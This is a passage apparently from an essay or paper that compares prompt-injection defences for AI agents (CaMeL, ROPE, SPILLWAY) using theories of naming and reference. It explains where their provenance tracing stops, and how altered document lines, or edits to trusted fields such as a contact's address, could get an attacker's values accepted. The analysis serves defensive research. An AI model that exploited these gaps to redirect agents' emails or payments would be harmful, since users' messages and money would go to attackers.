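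The conclusion is right as long as the record shows only which document a value came from. As with the address in the meeting notes, the honest and altered versions come from the same document but differ in who wrote the line. A more detailed record could distinguish them. Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could supply verified signatures, or separate protected fields from the rest of a document. If the electricity company signed its bills, ROPE could accept the account number whenever the user had asked to pay that company.

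### Where the trace stops

CaMeL comes closest to following a causal chain. It records how each value in a run came from earlier ones, back to the tool that first returned it. ROPE and SPILLWAY only check whether the final value appears in an accepted place. If an agent made up an address that happened to match the one in Chen's sender field, both systems could allow the email. On the causal theory, the agent would not have been referring to Chen, as with Koch's random name. Both systems check that the address has a suitable history, which the agent's own use of it may lack, though this difference seldom matters to the person waiting for the email.

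Even CaMeL's trace usually ends at a tool. None of these systems checks how an address got into the contact list. They treat an entry in certain places, such as a sender field or a list of past payments, as a naming act. Similarly, a clerk who looks up a child's name in a register of births accepts the entry without asking the parents what they called the child, even if the entry is forged.

The developers of these systems decide in advance which places count as registers. SPILLWAY lets the mail system identify who sent a message but doesn't let the message's author choose who receives the next one. This resembles Austin's point that only an appointed person can name a ship. But SPILLWAY gives authority to fields rather than to people, so anyone who can write to a trusted field gains the authority of the person who was supposed to fill it in. SPILLWAY would accept the thief's edit to Chen's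 record as readily as the administrator's.

Tracing a reference further back would require records that most tools don't provide, such as who last changed a contact's address and whether they were allowed to. Current tests give developers little reason to collect these records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no benchmark in its catalogue that evaluates a complete chain of provenance. AgentDojo's attacks fill in free text such as email bodies and, in one group of tasks, the name of a chat channel, but they never change the address in a contact record.
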